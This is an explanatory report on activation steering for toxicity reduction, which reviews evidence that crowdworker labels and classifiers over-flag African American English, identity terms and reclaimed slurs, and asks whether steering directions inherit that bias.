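# Representation steering, annotator bias and minority dialects

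## What is representation steering, and where do its safety directions come from?

Representation steering, also called activation steering, changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, a program alters its activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text. Researchers often use the technique to make a model's output less toxic. To do this, they need a direction, which is a pattern of change in the activations that separates toxic text from harmless text. Many such directions come from online comments that crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks over the internet, sorted into toxic and harmless. If the crowdworkers mistook one community's ordinary speech for abuse, steering with the resulting direction may also make the model avoid that speech.

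In a hypothetical example, someone writes a post in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak: "My brother be up at five every day cooking for us and don't nobody ever thank him." The writer is affectionate and a little annoyed on the brother's behalf. A crowdworker who does not know the variety might hear only hostility in "don't nobody ever" and label the post "toxic". If enough other workers do the same, the post becomes one of the toxic examples used to steer a model. When a user asks the steered model to continue the post in the same voice, it might write "He gets up early because he cares about his family", which is pleasant but no longer in the user's dialect.

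### How steering works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds an activation for the token, typically a list of a thousand numbers or more. That list can be treated as a position in a space with one dimension per number. Texts that share a property tend to land near each other, so a direction leads from the region of harmless texts to the region of toxic ones. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, trace representation steering to Plug and Play Language Models, a 2020 method that used classifiers to adjust activations. Later work replaced the classifiers with simple contrasts between two sets of texts.

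To build a toxicity direction, a researcher collects toxic and harmless texts, runs them through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. Each text has many tokens, so the researcher must also decide which activations to use. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, used the last token's activation, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, averaged the activations over all tokens.

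The most common way to get a direction from these recordings is to average the activations of the toxic texts and those of the harmless texts, then subtract one average from the other. This is called the difference of means. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, used it on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The alternative is to train a probe, a small classifier that sorts activations into toxic and harmless, and use its weights as the direction. Yang and colleagues trained probes on four models, and each classified more than 91% of held-out comments correctly. When they translated the probes back into the models' vocabularies, the nearest tokens were mostly obscenities. This suggests the directions may depend heavily on wording, but it is weak evidence about what else they capture, because the translation can only return words.

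Steering itself is one line of arithmetic:

h' = h − αv

Here h is the activation of one token at the chosen layer, v is the toxicity direction, which points from harmless to toxic, h' is the activation the model continues with, and α is the steering strength. If v is the plain difference of means, α = 1 moves the activation by the full distance between the two averages. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) uses a plus sign in the formula because its v points from toxic to harmless, but the operation is the same. Strengths are hard to compare between papers because some researchers first rescale v to length one, which changes the distance a given α represents.

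A higher α removes more toxicity and does more damage to the writing. On Gemma-2-2B, Yang and colleagues cut the average toxicity score from 0.488 to 0.260 by subtracting the probe direction. Log perplexity rose from 4.61 to 5.52. (Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model; here the text was ordinary Wikipedia prose, which the steered model handled less well.)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with toxic texts averaging (3, 1) and harmless texts averaging (1, 1). The difference between the averages is v = (2, 0), so subtracting v with α = 1 moves a token at (4, 5) to (2, 5). This works as intended if the first number encodes only toxicity, but if it also encodes dialect, the subtraction shifts both, because the formula cannot separate them.

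Instead of subtracting a fixed amount, one can project the direction out, which means deleting whatever part of the activation lies along v:

h' = h − ((h·v)/(v·v))v

The token at (4, 5) now lands on (0, 5), as does every other token whose second number is 5, so differences along v are gone. Singh and colleagues think this is a poor fit for toxicity, because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might even write toxic text more often. They also prove that the plain shift, which moves the toxic activations by the difference of means, changes them least in squared distance among all edits that combine a linear map with a shift and bring the toxic average onto the harmless average.

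Plain subtraction shifts the activation at every token, toxic or not, while conditional steering acts only when a detector is triggered. Singh and colleagues shift an activation only if it lies closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one, so a token at (1.5, 0) in the toy case would not move. Fereidouni and colleagues describe two other detectors. CAST compares the activation with a separate "condition" direction and turns steering on past a threshold, while DSAS uses a probe's output to scale the push up or down. Their own method also tests each number in the activation and leaves unchanged those that already look harmless.

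These methods are meant to avoid steering on harmless text, and they probably do for much of it. But they only avoid it when the detector classifies the text as harmless. A detector built from the same labels as the direction could flag the post about the brother, and steering would then be applied anyway. This is an inference from how the methods work, not a measurement.

### Who made the labels

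The choice of texts matters. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) point out in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that other factors that co-occur with the target concept in the data can contaminate the direction, so it helps to know how a comment comes to be classed as toxic.

Two collections are used repeatedly, and the labels for both come from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on online abuse. Makarov, Singh and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all used data from Jigsaw's toxic-comment competitions. Singh and colleagues used the toxic-comment classification challenge. It consists of comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and human raters labelled them, according to *jigsaw toxicity pred*, a page on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. A closely related release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, contains more than 100,000 such comments,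 which workers on the platform Crowdflower judged to be toxic or healthy.

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) gives the fullest account of this kind of labelling, for a related set of labels on personal attacks. Workers read a comment and answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They first had to pass a test of ten questions with known answers, and more such questions made up about a tenth of their later work. Anyone whose accuracy fell below 70% was removed. At least ten people judged each comment. Their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is not very high but is in line with other crowdsourced studies of online abuse.

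The test questions are a sensible way to catch careless workers, and they removed roughly the worst 2%. They do much less to catch an error that most workers share. If nearly everyone on the platform misreads a dialect in the same way, their ten judgments will match, and the agreement will look like a sign of quality. This is called annotation bias, meaning that labellers misjudge some kinds of text more than others.

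Sampling bias is a separate problem that can arise even if every label is right. Wulczyn and colleagues found that only 0.9% of a random sample of Wikipedia talk-page comments were attacks, too few to train on. They therefore added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. The toxic examples come disproportionately from certain people in certain quarrels, so words that were common in those quarrels will be over-represented among the toxic texts, whatever they mean elsewhere.

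The other collection is Civil Comments, about 1.8 million comments from news sites. *ConVAWG* (2026), for instance, takes its contrasting toxic and clean texts from it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that raters chose among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". It defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Raters therefore had to predict, in part, how other people would react, and their answers depended on which people they had in mind. They also did not see the post a comment replied to. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that between three and ten people rated each comment, though some comments went to far more.

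The votes are then combined into one label. According to Hugging Face's *civil comments*, the toxicity value in Civil Comments is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, so seven votes out of ten give 0.7. Jigsaw's competition on these data turned that value into a yes-or-no target with a cutoff of 0.5, according to Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. The example record on that page, a friendly comment with a score of 0, had four raters, and with that many raters, two votes are enough to label a comment toxic.

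The cutoff discards information about how much the raters agreed, which matters for dialect. A comment that all ten raters found vile and one that split them five to five get the same label, and a difference of means gives both the same weight. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried training classifiers on the fraction itself. These classifiers did better in all four comparisons, even at predicting what the majority would say. But a difference of means needs two groups of text, so whoever computes one has to choose a cutoff and put each disputed comment in one group or the other.

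### Directions without crowdworkers

Some directions are built without crowd labels. The toolkit of Siddique and colleagues can build one from written contrast prompts. It tells the model to act as if it were extremely "filled with love" or "filled with hate", attaches several hundred sentence openings to each instruction, and compares the activations. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the instruction, so the direction doesn't depend on any rater's opinion of a dialect. It could still be biased, because it reflects whatever the model associates with hate after training on a large body of human writing.

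Other researchers use a classifier to label examples. *LocUS* (2026) had the unsteered model complete prompts designed to provoke toxicity, scored the completions with a toxicity classifier, and took up to 512 toxic completions and as many harmless ones. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes a similar method for training probes. The model answers toxic prompts from Civil Comments, and a classifier marks each answer toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. People supplied some of the prompts but did not judge the answers.

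These labels may still carry crowdworker bias, because a toxicity classifier usually learns from text that people labelled. If the classifier over-flags African American English, meaning that it marks harmless text in the variety as harmful, its errors can indirectly affect the direction. However, the classifier is labelling the model's own completions, so there may be few such errors if the model rarely writes in the dialect. A finding about directions from human labels therefore does not automatically apply to directions from contrast prompts or classifier scores, and each needs its own test.

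### The speech at issue

African American English differs from Standard American English, the socially dominant variety, because it follows different grammatical rules, not because its speakers are careless. In "my brother be up at five", the habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly. "He be tired" means that he is often tired, whereas "he tired", with no verb, means that he is tired now. Standard American English has no single verb form reserved for that distinction. "Don't nobody ever thank him" means that nobody ever thanks him. It shows negative concord, in which several negative words express one negation, much as they do in standard Spanish. A reader who applies the rules of Standard American English will find mistakes in such sentences, and perhaps aggression, that a speaker of African American English does not.

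People use identity terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", both to describe themselves and to attack others. Borkan and colleagues found that 8% of all comments in Civil Comments counted as toxic, compared with 28% of those that raters tagged as referring to homosexual people. A direction derived from such data could encode "gay" itself as a sign of toxicity, although most of the tagged comments were not toxic.

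Reclaimed slurs are even harder to label. Members of a targeted group use the slur among themselves to express solidarity or pride. "Queer", for example, was long an insult, and many people now use it as a plain description of themselves. Whether the word hurts depends on who says it to whom, which a rater who sees one line of text often cannot know. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) observe in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* that some comments seem harmless within a group and toxic to outsiders. In their experiment, raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled comments about identity groups.

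### From labels to speech

The worry about steering and minority speech is a chain of claims:

1. The labels are biased. Crowdworkers mark harmless minority speech as toxic too often, or the collected examples tie its vocabulary to abuse.
2. The direction is biased. A difference of means or a probe built on those labels points partly towards the dialect, the identity term or the reclaimed slur.
3. The model's writing changes. Steering away from toxicity makes the model avoid or flatten that speech, or write it worse.

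Each claim needs its own evidence, because each could be false even if the ones before it are true. Wikipedia's talk pages may contain so little African American English that even badly biased labels barely change the average of the toxic texts. The direction may have a dialect component too small to alter any word at the strengths people use. Alternatively, the labels may be fair and the writing may still change, because the model already linked the dialect with hostility before steering.

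The kind of system an experiment tested also matters. If a classifier over-flags the post about the brother, that is good evidence of a problem with the labels or the sampling, and it makes a biased direction more likely. But it doesn't show what a steered model would write. Finding that out requires steering a model, giving it prompts in African American English, and comparing its responses with what the same model writes unsteered.

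## Why do toxicity labels mark African American English as offensive?

The best-supported claim in that chain is that the labels are biased. In several widely used datasets, tweets in African American English are much more likely than other tweets to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive". In one experiment, crowdworkers rated such tweets offensive less often when told which dialect they were reading. But part of the gap comes from how researchers collected the tweets, and it is less clear which raters mislabel the tweets. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Twitter, whereas many steering directions come from Wikipedia and news comments.

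### Dialect and labels on Twitter

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two collections of tweets. Thomas Davidson and others published the first in 2017. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary, and had at least three crowdworkers label each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. Antigoni Founta and others published the second in 2018. Five workers labeled each of its approximately 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

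Sap and colleagues estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English and correlated it with the labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.36 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. It was much weaker for the more severe labels, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful". So raters seem to have associated the dialect much more with rudeness than with hatred of a group.

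A single common word could produce such a correlation. To check, the researchers recomputed the correlations for each word in the vocabulary, leaving out the tweets that contained it. Almost all of the results held. The exception was "hateful", where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing the form of the n-word that ends in -a, a reclaimed slur.

They then trained a neural network on each dataset. Among tweets that the raters had not called offensive, the Davidson classifier flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in Standard American English. The Founta classifier wrongly marked 26% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. These errors are measured against the raters' own labels, so the classifiers were harsher on the dialect than the raters were.

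The same Davidson classifier agreed with the raters on 94% of the tweets in African American English, yet it had a false positive rate of 46% on them. Both figures can be true only if the raters had labeled at least seven in eight of those tweets offensive. An ordinary sample of a community's speech would not have such a high share, which is a first hint that the collection method matters as well as the raters.

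Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 56 million tweets that nobody had selected for abuse. The Davidson classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 39% of being offensive, against 19% for Standard American English. In a smaller set of tweets from 4,132 users who had reported their own race, the figures were 20% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. Calling these gaps bias assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. Sap and colleagues stated this assumption but did not test it. It's a reasonable default, but the size of the bias depends on it.

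### Telling raters the dialect

A correlation can't show whether raters misread the dialect or the tweets were rude, so the researchers ran an experiment that changed what raters knew while keeping the tweets the same. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and recruited separate groups of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw its likely dialect, and 81 saw the tweet with its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Each group gave every tweet five ratings.

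Workers were asked whether a tweet could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, they answered "yes" 42.5% of the time in the control condition, 33.1% when they saw the dialect and 30.1% when they saw the race. Workers were also asked whether the tweet offended them personally. The share who said "yes" fell from 26.9% in the control condition to 23.2% when they saw the dialect and 18.0% when they saw the race, but the change in the average rating was statistically significant only in the race condition.

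This is the most direct evidence of annotation bias, because workers labeled the same tweets differently. But the extra instructions also told workers that certain expressions, such as the suffix "-ass", are harmless in African American English. Some of the drop may therefore come from workers applying a rule about a few words, without understanding the dialect any better. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that labels depend on what raters know, but it can't show how many of the original labels were wrong, because no panel of dialect speakers supplied a correct answer for each tweet.

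### How researchers identify the dialect

The studies discussed here infer a tweet's dialect instead of asking the person who wrote it, and most use a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. They collected tweets with US locations, matched each one to census figures for the surrounding block group (a small census area), and worked out which words go with mostly Black, white, Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods. The model estimates how much of a new tweet's language belongs to each group. Researchers then set a cutoff, often 80%, or take the most probable dialect, as *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) does in some of its experiments. The language labelled Standard American English in these comparisons is, strictly speaking, language typical of white neighbourhoods.

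Tweets that score high on the Black-associated part of the model show the spellings, vocabulary and grammar that linguists have documented in African American English. But neighbourhood only roughly predicts a person's race, and many Black Americans use the dialect only sometimes or never. In the dataset with self-reported race, the model's score had a correlation of just 0.21 with being African American. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls the recognition of dialect from written text "tricky and contended" and warns that it can become a proxy for race.

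If the model misclassified tweets at random, the two groups would look more alike and the measured gap would shrink. The model's reliance on words creates a more worrying error, which would widen the gap. A swear word that is common in Black neighbourhoods makes a tweet more likely to be classified as African American English and more likely to be rated offensive. Dialect scores and offensiveness ratings would then rise together even if no rater had misread anything.

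The comparison by self-reported race avoids this problem because people's own answers define the groups. It gave a ratio of about 1.5, compared with about 2 in the model-based comparison. This suggests that the gap is real but its exact size is uncertain. The lower ratio doesn't mean that a quarter of the effect was an artefact, since many African American writers in that set were presumably using Standard American English, which would shrink the difference.

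### Five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a similar test on five datasets, including the two above. Waseem and Hovy had collected and labelled the third themselves, looking for racism and sexism. For the fourth, Waseem had asked feminist and anti-racism activists to label tweets from the same collection. Golbeck and others had labelled the fifth for harassment.

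The researchers trained one classifier on each dataset, using only counts of words and short phrases. They then used the dialect model to pick Twitter users whose language scored at least 80% for either dialect, which gave them 1.1 million tweets in African American English and 14.5 million in Standard American English. From each set they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets and recorded how many each classifier flagged.

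| Training dataset | Category | African American English | Standard American English | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
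| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

In almost every comparison, the classifiers flag tweets in African American English more often than tweets in the other dialect. The exception is racism in the Waseem and Hovy data, where the classifier flagged almost no tweets in either dialect. Using expert labellers did not remove the gap, since the classifier trained on activists' labels still called tweets in African American English sexist about twice as often as the others.

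Nobody had labelled the tweets that Davidson and colleagues tested, so the table gives flagging rates, not error rates. The gaps may exist because one group used more of the words that all raters dislike. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on tweets containing a particular word, either the n-word ending in -a or "bitch". The gaps mostly shrank but persisted, and the researchers conclude that such words don't fully explain the bias.

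The details are more mixed than that conclusion suggests, because classifiers trained on the two largest datasets flag tweets containing certain words whichever dialect they appear to be in. The Founta classifier flagged more than 99% of tweets containing "bitch" in both groups and differed only in how severe a label it chose: it called 7.4% of those in African American English hate speech, against 2.7% of the others, and nearly all the rest abusive. The Davidson classifier did much the same with the n-word, though it labeled fewer of the African American English tweets hate speech (58%, against 65% for Standard American English).

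Still, those two words can't explain most of the gap. They appear in at most 4% of the tweets in African American English, while the Founta classifier flagged 29% of all the tweets in that dialect as hateful or abusive, compared with 14% of the others. At least ten percentage points of the gap must come from something else, such as other swear words, the topics people discuss, or the grammar.

### Words or grammar?

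Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of grammar and word choice. They adapted BERT, a language model often used to classify text, into two classifiers, one trained on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset. They ran both on 50,000 tweets that a dialect model rated at least 90% likely to be in African American English. The Davidson classifier labeled 28% of the tweets offensive, and the Founta classifier labeled 20% abusive and 5% hateful.

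For the test of word choice, they took about 6,000 tweets with swear words and replaced each swear word with a milder one of similar meaning. The effect was large:

| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% |

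Even after the change, the Davidson classifier called 64% of these tweets offensive, more than twice the rate for the full set. Clumsy replacements probably explain some of that. When the researchers checked 50 tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning, and some of the substitutes were still a little rude (such as "butt"). Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the work and broadly confirmed the result, but the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacement words.

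Harris and colleagues listed grammatical phrases typical of African American English under four headings: auxiliary verbs such as "finna" (about to), markers such as the habitual "be", words such as "ain't" that come before a verb, and sentence patterns such as negative concord. The Davidson classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets under each heading as offensive, about the same as the 28% for all tweets. The researchers conclude that these four kinds of grammar have little effect on the classifier's labels.

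The conclusion about grammar is weaker than the one about swearing. The test compared tweets containing a listed phrase only with other tweets in African American English. If those other tweets had dialect features that the list missed, the test could show no effect even if grammar mattered a good deal. Only 138 tweets were in the category that includes negative concord. A better test would compare pairs of texts that have the same meaning and differ only in dialect. Harris and colleagues themselves recommend comparing the grammar with its Standard American English equivalent.

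On this evidence, casual swearing and reclaimed slurs are probably the largest source of over-flagging in classifiers. A post with dialect grammar but no swear words, like the one about the brother who gets up at five, is probably less likely to be wrongly flagged than one that says "his ass" where Standard American English has "him". These experiments don't show how large the difference is.

### Bad labels or a skewed sample?

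Suppose a researcher searches Twitter for insults and finds 1,000 tweets in African American English, of which 800 are insulting. The researcher then adds 9,000 random tweets in Standard American English, of which 450 are insulting. Every label is correct, but a classifier trained on this mixture will still learn to associate dialect words such as "finna" with insults, because 80% of the tweets in the dialect are insulting and only 5% of the others are. This is sampling bias without annotation bias. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) makes the same point and warns that a classifier may amplify the false link between the dialect and abuse.

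Annotation bias and sampling bias produce the same errors in a trained classifier, so researchers can't distinguish them from the false positive rates or the table of five datasets. To detect annotation bias, they have to keep the texts fixed and change the raters or what the raters know, as the dialect experiment did, while detecting sampling bias requires examining how the texts got into the dataset.

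There is also good evidence of sampling bias. Davidson and colleagues explain that African American English is over-represented in the 2017 dataset because some of the Hatebase terms used to find tweets were especially common among its speakers. Sap and colleagues note that in the Waseem and Hovy data, two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on these tweets may largely learn the habits of three people. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, grouped the Founta tweets by topic and found that some topics were both strongly associated with African American English and disproportionately labelled abusive. A dialect can therefore become associated with abuse through topic, as well as through its grammar and swear words.

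None of these studies measures how much of the gap each cause explains. In the experiment, telling workers the author's likely race cut the share of "yes" answers from 42.5% to 30.1%, a fall of just under a third. That would not be enough to close a twofold gap. The two figures come from different samples and measure different things, so this is only a guess, but it suggests that having better-informed raters relabel the same tweets would leave a fair amount of bias in place.

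It is also unclear how far this applies to the Jigsaw comments, which did not come from searching Twitter for slurs. The closest evidence concerns Perspective, Jigsaw's public service for scoring toxicity, an early version of which was trained on Wikipedia talk-page comments. When Sap and colleagues tested it in 2018, it scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, at 95%. Its scores correlated with the dialect at 0.31 on the Davidson tweets and 0.45 on the Founta tweets, but at only 0.06 on tweets that nobody had selected for abuse. Part of that drop may be because correlations tend to be small when few of the texts belong to one of the groups. A system trained on Jigsaw's labels therefore seems to penalise the dialect, although these figures don't show whether the raters or the choice of comments caused it.

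### Who does the labelling

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether white raters misread African American English more than Black raters do, as one might expect if raters misread the dialect, and found no such difference.

American participants rated posts in two studies. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five of the posts were in African American English, five were vulgar and five expressed anti-Black views. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, and six people rated each post. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard psychological scale for racist attitudes.

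In the first study, people who scored higher for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate the posts in African American English as racist. The correlation of 0.089 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. No belief or identity predicted how *offensive* people found these posts, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly. In the second study, where the posts could also contain swear words, conservative raters found the dialect somewhat more offensive and more racist. This link was strongest for posts containing the reclaimed n-word.

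Several works, including *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), cite this research as showing that raters with racist beliefs are more likely to call African American English toxic. This is accurate but can make the effect sound strong, when beliefs explain very little of why one person objects to the dialect and another doesn't. The strong effect in the first study was for the anti-Black posts, which raters who scored higher on the same racist-beliefs scale tended to rate as less racist (a correlation of −0.57).

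Goyal and colleagues studied raters' identity on a larger scale, using Civil Comments, the dataset behind several of the steering directions described earlier. They recruited three pools of American raters, one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments, for 382,500 ratings in all.

The African American pool and the control pool were about equally likely to call a comment toxic. The odds for the control pool were 0.986 times those for the African American pool, a difference that could easily be chance. On narrower questions, the control pool was less likely to see a threat or an attack on someone's identity, and slightly more likely to see an insult.

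Two pools of raters can give equal ratings on average and still disagree about particular comments. On 12% of the comments, the two pools' average ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. One sarcastic comment said a man was "not brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. All five control raters found it toxic and none of the African American raters did, presumably because they read it as a complaint about racism. But any two groups of five people will differ on some comments, and without a second control pool it is impossible to tell how much of the 12% is due to the raters' identity.

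Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's ratings, and neither classifier was clearly better. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, the classifier trained on African American raters' labels scored 0.709 and the control classifier scored 0.746, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Civil Comments, the first classifier scored higher, with 0.914 against 0.903 for the control.

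Most of the identity-related comments in this study were *about* Black or LGBTQ people. The researchers did not select for dialect, and they note that discussions within a community would be a better source than discussions about it. The result is therefore good evidence that changing the raters' race would not much change the average Civil Comments label, but it provides very little evidence about comments written in African American English.

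### Can demographics predict a rater's label?

Several recent studies examine more generally whether a rater's background helps predict how that person will label a text. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that it does if a model combines many attributes. Their model uses the text and the rater's education, politics, age, gender, race and other details. On a hate-speech dataset, it predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model given only the text. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

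They present this as a reply to Orlikowski and others, who found in 2023 that adding demographic groups to a model did not improve it. But most of the gain on hate speech disappears when a different language model turns the text into numbers. With BERT, the text-only version scored 0.698 and the demographic version 0.708. With RoBERTa, a related model, the scores were 0.702 and 0.710. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On a toxicity dataset the gain was steadier, at 0.03 to 0.04 with these two models. Race was also among the weaker signals in the representations their model learned, well behind education and political ideology.

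Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, asked five open language models to rate texts as a person with certain attributes would. On toxicity, four of the five models agreed most with human raters when the prompt gave one to three attributes. Mistral had the best result, with agreement rising from 0.276 to 0.323 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the prompt mentioned LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Giving all eight attributes was never best. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that some attributes are hard to use because subgroups within them interpret the same words in opposite ways.

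Other studies found that demographics mattered less. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, predicted individual toxicity ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. When their models already had a person's ratings of other texts and answers to a short survey, adding demographics reduced the average error by only 0.01 in three of four models, but from 0.69 to 0.61 in the fourth. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared labels from three language models with those of human raters. The models' chance of agreeing with any demographic group stayed between 46% and 55%, and the group they agreed with most changed from one dataset to the next. The amount of disagreement among human raters predicted the models' agreement with them far better than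 demographics did.

Given these studies, recruiting raters of a different race is unlikely to fix toxicity labels in general by itself. The studies are less informative about dialect, because none of them analysed texts in African American English separately. If such texts made up 1% of a dataset, raters of different races could disagree sharply about them without changing the averages much. The 2021 study by Sap and colleagues examined the dialect directly and also found no difference between Black and white raters.

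Raters' familiarity with the dialect may matter, and race is probably a poor stand-in for it, because some Black Americans don't use African American English and plenty of other people understand it. In the experiment that told workers the likely dialect, that information alone changed their ratings, which is consistent with this explanation. But it is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies measured how well raters knew the dialect.

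### What a majority vote does to the error

If familiarity is what counts, the outcome depends on how many raters have it. Take an invented example in which five independent raters judge a harmless post in African American English. A rater who knows the dialect calls it toxic with probability 0.1, and one who doesn't with probability 0.4. If one rater in five on average knows the dialect, the chance that any given vote is "toxic" is

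0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34

The majority is wrong when at least three of the five votes are "toxic", which happens with probability

10(0.34)³(0.66)² + 5(0.34)⁴(0.66) + (0.34)⁵ ≈ 0.22

So about 22% of such posts get the wrong label. If all five raters know the dialect, each rater's chance of error is 0.1 instead of 0.34, and the share of wrong labels falls to about 0.9%. If none of them know it, the share rises to about 32%.

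Voting lowers the error rate here from 34% for a single rater to 22% for five, and 25 raters would lower it to about 5%. But this works only because most raters get the post right. If those who don't know the dialect called it toxic with probability 0.7, each vote would be wrong 58% of the time. Five raters would then get the label wrong in about 65% of cases and 25 raters in nearly 80%, so adding more people from the same pool would make the labels worse.

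The cutoff also matters. In Jigsaw's competition, two votes out of four are enough to label a post toxic. With the original probabilities, that rule would mislabel the harmless post about 42% of the time.

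## Do moderation systems still flag identity terms and reclaimed slurs?

Moderation systems mostly still flag both, though less consistently than a few years ago. In tests from around 2024, several commercial moderation services still gave harmless sentences higher toxicity scores when they mentioned gay people, while at least one had largely fixed the problem for other groups. Systems handle reclaimed slurs worse. In a 2026 audit, one guard model (a language model trained to judge whether text is safe) flagged every reclaimed use in the test. But people from the communities concerned often disagree about which uses are reclaimed, so it is hard to say how many of these decisions are wrong. This evidence all comes from systems that classify text, not from steered models.

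### How identity terms became signals of toxicity

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) tested toxicity classifiers on Wikipedia talk-page comments, the same source that later supplied several steering directions, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They also built an artificial test set by putting different identity terms into fixed phrases, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". Only the identity term changes, so any difference in score must come from that term. They showed that imbalances in the training data can cause such differences. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of toxicity classifiers that marked "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless.

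Suppose a training set has 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 30 of the toxic comments and 20 of the harmless ones. Only 10% of all comments are toxic, but 60% of those containing "gay" are. If the other words in "I'm a gay man who likes gardening" are neutral, a simple classifier trained on these comments gives the sentence a toxicity score of 60%.

The classifier's estimate is accurate for its training data, where 30 of the 50 comments containing the word were toxic. But the data included few comments from people who use the word to describe themselves, and this sampling bias causes errors on their text. If the word had appeared in 200 harmless comments instead of 20, the same 30 toxic comments would give an estimate of 13%. A more capable classifier can also use the surrounding words, but it still needs harmless examples to learn which contexts are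 harmless.

Real datasets can be more lopsided than this. HateXplain is a collection of social media posts that researchers use to train and test hate-speech detectors. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found that 85% of its sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled "hate".

### Drag queens and reclaimed slurs

A community's style of talk can raise toxicity scores, just as a single word can. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, scored tweets by prominent American drag queens with Jigsaw's Perspective. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attribute this to "mock impoliteness", friendly insults that LGBTQ people trade partly to cope with hostility from others.

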